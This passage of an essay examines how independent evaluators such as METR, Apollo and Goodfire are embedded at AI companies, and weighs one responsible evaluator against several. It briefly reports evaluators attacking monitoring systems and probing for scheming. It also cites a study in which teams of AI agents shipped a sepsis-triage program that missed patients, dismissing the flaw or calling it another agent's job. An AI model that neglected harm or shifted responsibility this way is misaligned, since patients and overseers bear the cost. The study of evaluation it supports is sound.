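| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; four claims about subversion | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; restrictions on using what employees say |
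| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Samples of models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; misaligned behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Models' internal workings; monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

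Transluce also signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), all four organisations publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, which is less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

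Companies' right to withdraw from METR's exercise unannounced is the weakest term in the table, because it can make the industry look safer than it is. If ten companies start, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw, readers will see serious problems at one company in eight (12.5 per cent) instead of three in ten (30 per cent). METR offered this right partly to preserve its working relationships with companies. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for reporting all this, but its account is evidence that evaluators soften their criticism to keep their access.

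#### Redactions and remarks

Evaluators who are otherwise free to publish may still lose much of their evidence if a company can redact trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial freedom. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

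Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study keep readers from checking the reasoning, so the report is a poor venue for criticism of METR itself. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures are much better than silent redaction, since readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

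Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule may keep Apollo from reporting a misunderstood remark as a finding. But employees are most useful when they mention something the company would prefer not to confirm, and many such remarks will be hard to verify independently.

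#### Money

METR does not accept payment from the leading AI companies, but it says on its home page that several have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. OpenAI is giving Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work.

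### Are these evaluators different enough?

The outside evaluators use quite different methods, so they probably don't all miss the same faults. METR attacks monitoring systems and searches records of agents' behaviour, Goodfire inspects models' internal workings, and Apollo specialises in scheming. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

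But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. If SecureBio disagreed with METR about a risk, it might have less evidence and less freedom to say so. Longino's tempered equality allows unequal standing only when people have earned it by how they respond to criticism, and a new evaluator hasn't had the chance to earn or lose standing. Different access may be sensible when evaluators cover different subjects, such as biology and monitoring, but it is harder to defend when they address the same question.

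At OpenAI, Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour that arose during training. If they examine some of the same models separately before sharing their findings, the overlap would help estimate how much both had missed.

#### Who knows whom

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has long worried about dangerous AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

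METR replies that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at leading companies are well placed to evaluate models. Both replies are reasonable, and the timing answers the charge of a formal conflict of interest. But in defending these evaluators' expertise, the companies and officials concede that evaluators and companies recruit from the same small group.

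These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. People from effective altruism may be too ready to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, and people with friends at a company may be too ready to believe its explanations. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too confident that one company will deal with it.

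Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that free tokens are a valuable gift even if METR never resells them. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but can't prove it.

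The complaint about size is fair, but METR can address it, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's need for access seems more worrying than the indirect funding, because the company under review can decide not to invite METR back, while a donor several steps removed would have trouble influencing a particular finding. The Forum's condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding, but an evaluator needs similar protection against losing access.

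#### Who is missing

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no evaluator that specialises in discrimination, as Buolamwini's group does, and OpenAI's first assessments leave out discriminatory harms. Harding would advise the companies to look for evaluators among the people who suffer those harms.

Independent researchers who aren't invited in have to study models from outside. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that they need accounts, which companies can restrict, and that many companies block requests or limit their models in ways that hinder safety research. The signatories of the Forum's letter therefore want broader access for independent researchers as well as embedded evaluators.

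Rival companies are also absent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Popper would have liked the idea because rivals are motivated to find faults, though they are also motivated to take secrets. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect secrets but make it harder for outsiders to compare companies, which is one of their main advantages over insiders. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies haven't imposed such a ban on whole organisations.

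### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

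The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts may be true, if the researchers broke a rule while raising a legitimate concern. Whichever is right, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one apparently over contact with an evaluator, will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

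OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what employees may discuss, and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement. The Forum's condition on access includes candid conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only evaluators. Employees who could lose their jobs over these conversations need protection at least as much as evaluators do.

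### Access, evidence and response

Companies should remember the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) when they announce new evaluators. During the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant data about its infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

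Even complete access may produce little evidence if nobody has time to use it. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one of every 100,000 transcripts. An evaluator who reads 10,000 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an example, and would have to read about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the evaluator found none, the company could truthfully report that the evaluator had access to everything and found nothing. Evaluators therefore need good search methods as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said when METR's team moved into Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

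Access still matters. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system could hardly have found its vulnerabilities by sending questions to a finished model.

Good evidence may also have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from the previous three and a half years. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a mitigation, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

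Companies may have fixed some of the problems in the other 86 per cent of findings quietly, or without crediting the evaluator. The definition would probably also exclude Anthropic's correction of its statement about training pressure, which changed a report rather than a model. But if a company doesn't say what it did about a criticism, other critics can't judge whether the response was adequate. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, and then report on their progress. This would take companies little effort and make uptake much easier to check.

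### What the law adds

Almost everything the companies have granted so far is voluntary. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but as Gyges points out, bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't opt out of their supervision. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

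Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It also calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. A company and an evaluator could use the word to justify very different terms. The Forum's comparison with senior employees is a better standard because someone can check whether it has been met.

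Illinois goes further with SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and from then on these developers will not be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators. The law also requires them to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

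The audit checks only whether the developer has complied with these requirements, so an auditor could approve a company that met them all and still released a dangerous model. The developer also hires the auditor, so it keeps some of the influence it now has over evaluators. The clause requires only "a third party", so a company needs just one auditor and could use the same one every year.

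## The case for one responsible evaluator

Illinois may be right to require only one auditor. If a single organisation checks a company's models, everyone knows who was responsible for finding faults and whom to question if one is missed, whereas five organisations may each assume that another has looked.

### When everyone can leave it to someone else

People are less likely to deal with a problem when they think others could deal with it too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard what they took to be another person having a seizure. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of participants helped when they thought they were alone with the victim, but only 31 per cent did when they thought four others could hear.

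If five people each help 31 per cent of the time, and decide independently, at least one of them will help 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.69⁵). One person who feels solely responsible helps almost as often. On these figures, a company that hired five evaluators instead of one would pay five times as much without raising the chance that someone acts.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least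 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't achieve both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14.

The job went either to a single agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the agents instead built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

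An AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis task to see what had gone wrong. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it if they did notice. Agents in teams more often ignored the problem, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said that fixing it was another agent's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried changing how the team worked. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

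| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any part of it. The adjustment suggests that a lead helps mainly by getting someone to check and fix the program. This is weaker evidence than the improvements, because the researchers did not control which teams ran tests. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help. Making the manager responsible for concerns that coders reported didn't reliably help either, perhaps because the coders had to notice the problems first.

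We should be careful about applying this to organisations. The agents were building a product together rather than judging one separately, and each coder had to stay within its own module. They were also copies of one model with no reputation to lose, whereas METR would be embarrassed to miss a serious fault. The results probably apply best when a company gives each evaluator its own subject. For example, the gap in Anthropic's classifier for chemical and biological weapons was outside the sections that METR reviewed.

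Even where the results apply, they don't favour a single evaluator. The team with a safety lead still had nine agents, and it did about as well as one agent alone. A company could keep several evaluators and give one of them the duty and the access to examine the whole system.

### Who can answer for the whole?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2013 the philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla questioned whether anyone can answer for the results of research by people from many fields, whose methods and standards are mostly opaque to one another. This is a different problem from diffusion of responsibility, which is about whether anyone acts. The three philosophers allow that differences in standards may cancel out well enough to make the result reliable, but argue that this doesn't make anyone accountable for it, and they don't offer an alternative.

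Large scientific papers show how bad this can get. According to Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?*, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors. Many had not read it, and a good number were dead. In *Author TBD*, Kukla argues that even the best medical research is in an important sense unauthored, and that procedures can't easily fix this.

Something similar could happen with AI evaluators. One might approve a model assuming that the company's monitoring will catch any rare misbehaviour, while another approves the monitoring assuming that misbehaviour will be too rare to overwhelm it. Both reports could be competent even though nobody has checked the two assumptions together.

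The philosopher Søren Klausen replied that this kind of accountability is desirable but that scientific knowledge doesn't require it. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, asks how we could then tell science from gossip, which also spreads through a group until nobody in particular takes responsibility for it. Klausen may be right about knowledge, but oversight needs accountability because someone has to act on the faults it finds.

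One party can be responsible for a verdict without doing all the work. Habgood-Coote proposes replacing authorship with four roles: contributor, writer, spokesperson and guarantor. The paper uses these roles itself, listing dozens of contributors but only Habgood-Coote in the other three roles. The ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, is stricter. Every author must agree to be accountable for the whole work and should know which co-author is responsible for which part. Chatbots can't be authors under this guidance because they can't take responsibility. By that standard, an AI judge could contribute to a safety verdict but not be its guarantor.

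Longino's account also gives duties to individuals. Rolin (2015) points out in *Values in Science* that the norm of uptake obliges each scientist to respond to criticism. A guarantor for a safety verdict could have the same duty, and would then have to answer the other evaluators' objections in writing instead of just adding up their votes.

### Picking the most lenient evaluator

A company with several evaluators may also be able to choose whose verdict the public sees. In the earlier example, five independent evaluators each miss a fault 40 per cent of the time. If the company has to publish all five reports, at least one will almost certainly mention the fault. If it can choose which report to publish, it will have a clean one 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), compared with 40 per cent if it had only one evaluator.

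Companies that sell bonds have long had this choice, because they pay agencies to rate how safe the bonds are. In the model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), sellers can see several ratings and disclose only the best. Sellers gain little from this when a bond is simple, because the agencies mostly agree, but they gain more when it is complex and the ratings differ. This is worrying for AI models, which are much harder to rate than bonds.

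The evidence from real bonds is mixed, but much of it fits the model. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that new corporate bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies biased in the company's favour, especially when the bonds were complex. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, though investors allowed for the bias. *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?* also reports strong evidence that American companies sought a third rating when they expected a favourable one. But Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, concluded that companies get extra ratings mainly because regulations make them useful.

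Kronlund found the strongest bias among bonds with only one rating, which weakens the case for a single evaluator. This makes sense because a company that picks its only evaluator can pick the most lenient one. Hiring more evaluators makes that harder, as long as the company can't hide their reports.

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* explains why hiding reports works. If investors don't know which ratings a company obtained, they can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never existed. AI companies could therefore announce each evaluation before it starts and say publicly if it ends early. METR's exercise with four companies lacked this safeguard, since any of them could have left without a public announcement. Announcements still wouldn't stop a company from hiring five lenient evaluators. To prevent that, somebody else has to choose the evaluators, even if there is only one.

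### Few experts and many secrets

Few people know how to attack a monitoring system or interpret a model's internal workings. If five organisations compete for them, each may have too few to do the job properly. Every organisation with deep access also takes up the time of the AI company's staff and could leak the company's secrets.

Each added evaluator increases these drawbacks and brings less benefit than the one before. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous fault, each evaluator independently misses 40 per cent of faults, and a single report of a fault stops a release. Suppose also that each evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious leak during a review. I made these numbers up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

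| Evaluator added | Faulty releases prevented per 1,000 models | Extra reviews with a leak per 1,000 | How many times worse than a leak a faulty release must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 24 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Third | 10 | 19 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| Fifth | 2 | 18 | 12 |

The second evaluator is worth adding even if a leak is slightly worse than a faulty release, but the fifth is worth adding only if a faulty release is about 12 times as bad as a leak. The case for later evaluators is weaker still if they share blind spots, or if we count the false alarms from letting any one of them block a release. These are good reasons not to give many organisations deep access, but they only weakly support stopping at one evaluator, unless a leak would itself be a catastrophe, as it might be if criminals obtained a dangerous model.

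A company can also have many critics without showing all of them its confidential material. Two evaluators with different methods could examine that material, and everyone else could criticise what they publish. The critics would then at least have two interpretations of the evidence to compare.

### Deadlines and disagreement

A company may have a week to decide whether to release a model, and five evaluators may not agree, or even finish, by then. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five will is only about 33 per cent. A company that has to wait for everyone will often be late, and one that would rather not act can use the disagreement as a reason to do nothing, much as tobacco companies did.

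But there is a 94 per cent chance that at least three of the five evaluators will finish on time, so the company needn't wait for unanimity or a full set of reports. It does need to decide in advance what happens if the evaluators still disagree at the deadline. If the release goes ahead by default, the company benefits from prolonging disputes, but if it has to wait, one stubborn evaluator can delay it indefinitely. It seems better to name one person who must decide by the deadline and give reasons for overruling any evaluator.

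Kronlund found that companies often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold their bonds. An AI company could similarly abuse the deadline by giving its toughest evaluator access last. To discourage this, the rule could extend the deadline by however long the company kept an evaluator waiting.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a well-known example of one body being responsible for a verdict. The statute, which GovInfo reproduces, makes the Board responsible for establishing the facts and probable cause of an aircraft accident. Each investigation has an investigator-in-charge. An older version of the rules, in Chan Robles' *Title 49*, let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carry out some investigations for the Board, but the Board alone remained responsible for determining the cause.

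Yet the Board doesn't work alone. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents a year, so it borrows expertise by making other organisations parties to an investigation. The FAA is a party by law, and the Board chooses the rest. They can include the company that made the aircraft, which knows it well and has an obvious interest in the findings. The NTSB lets parties help find the facts, but excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone pursuing a lawsuit.

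Critics can also challenge the verdict afterwards. In February 2024, more than five years after a crash at Memphis, Indiana, the Board withdrew its finding about the cause. It did so in response to a petition from Tamarack Aerospace Group, which had made a wing modification on the aircraft and had a financial interest in the finding. According to a JD Supra article by a law firm that helped Tamarack, the Board decided that the evidence did not sufficiently show that the modification had caused the accident. It corrected several factual findings and completely rewrote the probable cause.

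Other critics have failed to change the conclusions they challenged. Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* describes a petitioner, Joshi, who submitted a reconstruction of a flight to the National Transportation Safety Board, including some evidence the Board had not considered. The Board reviewed it, found fault with the method and kept its conclusion. A court then held that the Board's findings were not subject to judicial review, so Joshi had no one else to appeal to. The Board may well have been right about the reconstruction, but it was judging a criticism of its own work.

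The arguments for a single evaluator are that someone should have to examine the whole system, answer for the verdict and meet the deadline. These mostly support having one body that decides. They give much less support to letting only that body judge the evidence. The NTSB officially determines the cause of a crash, but other people examine the evidence with it, and some of them can show that it was wrong.

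The Board also has advantages that an AI evaluator lacks. An airline can't choose a more lenient investigator, and the Board can take years to reach a verdict because the crash has already happened. An AI company usually makes its own release decisions and also chooses who may examine the evidence. Naming one responsible evaluator would do little good if the company could still replace it.

A regulator that adopted the Board's petition process for AI should let more people submit petitions. According to FindLaw, the Board considers petitions only from parties and other people with a direct interest in the investigation. An independent researcher who discovers that a model recognises its safety tests may have no such interest, but the evaluator should still have to read the evidence and reply.
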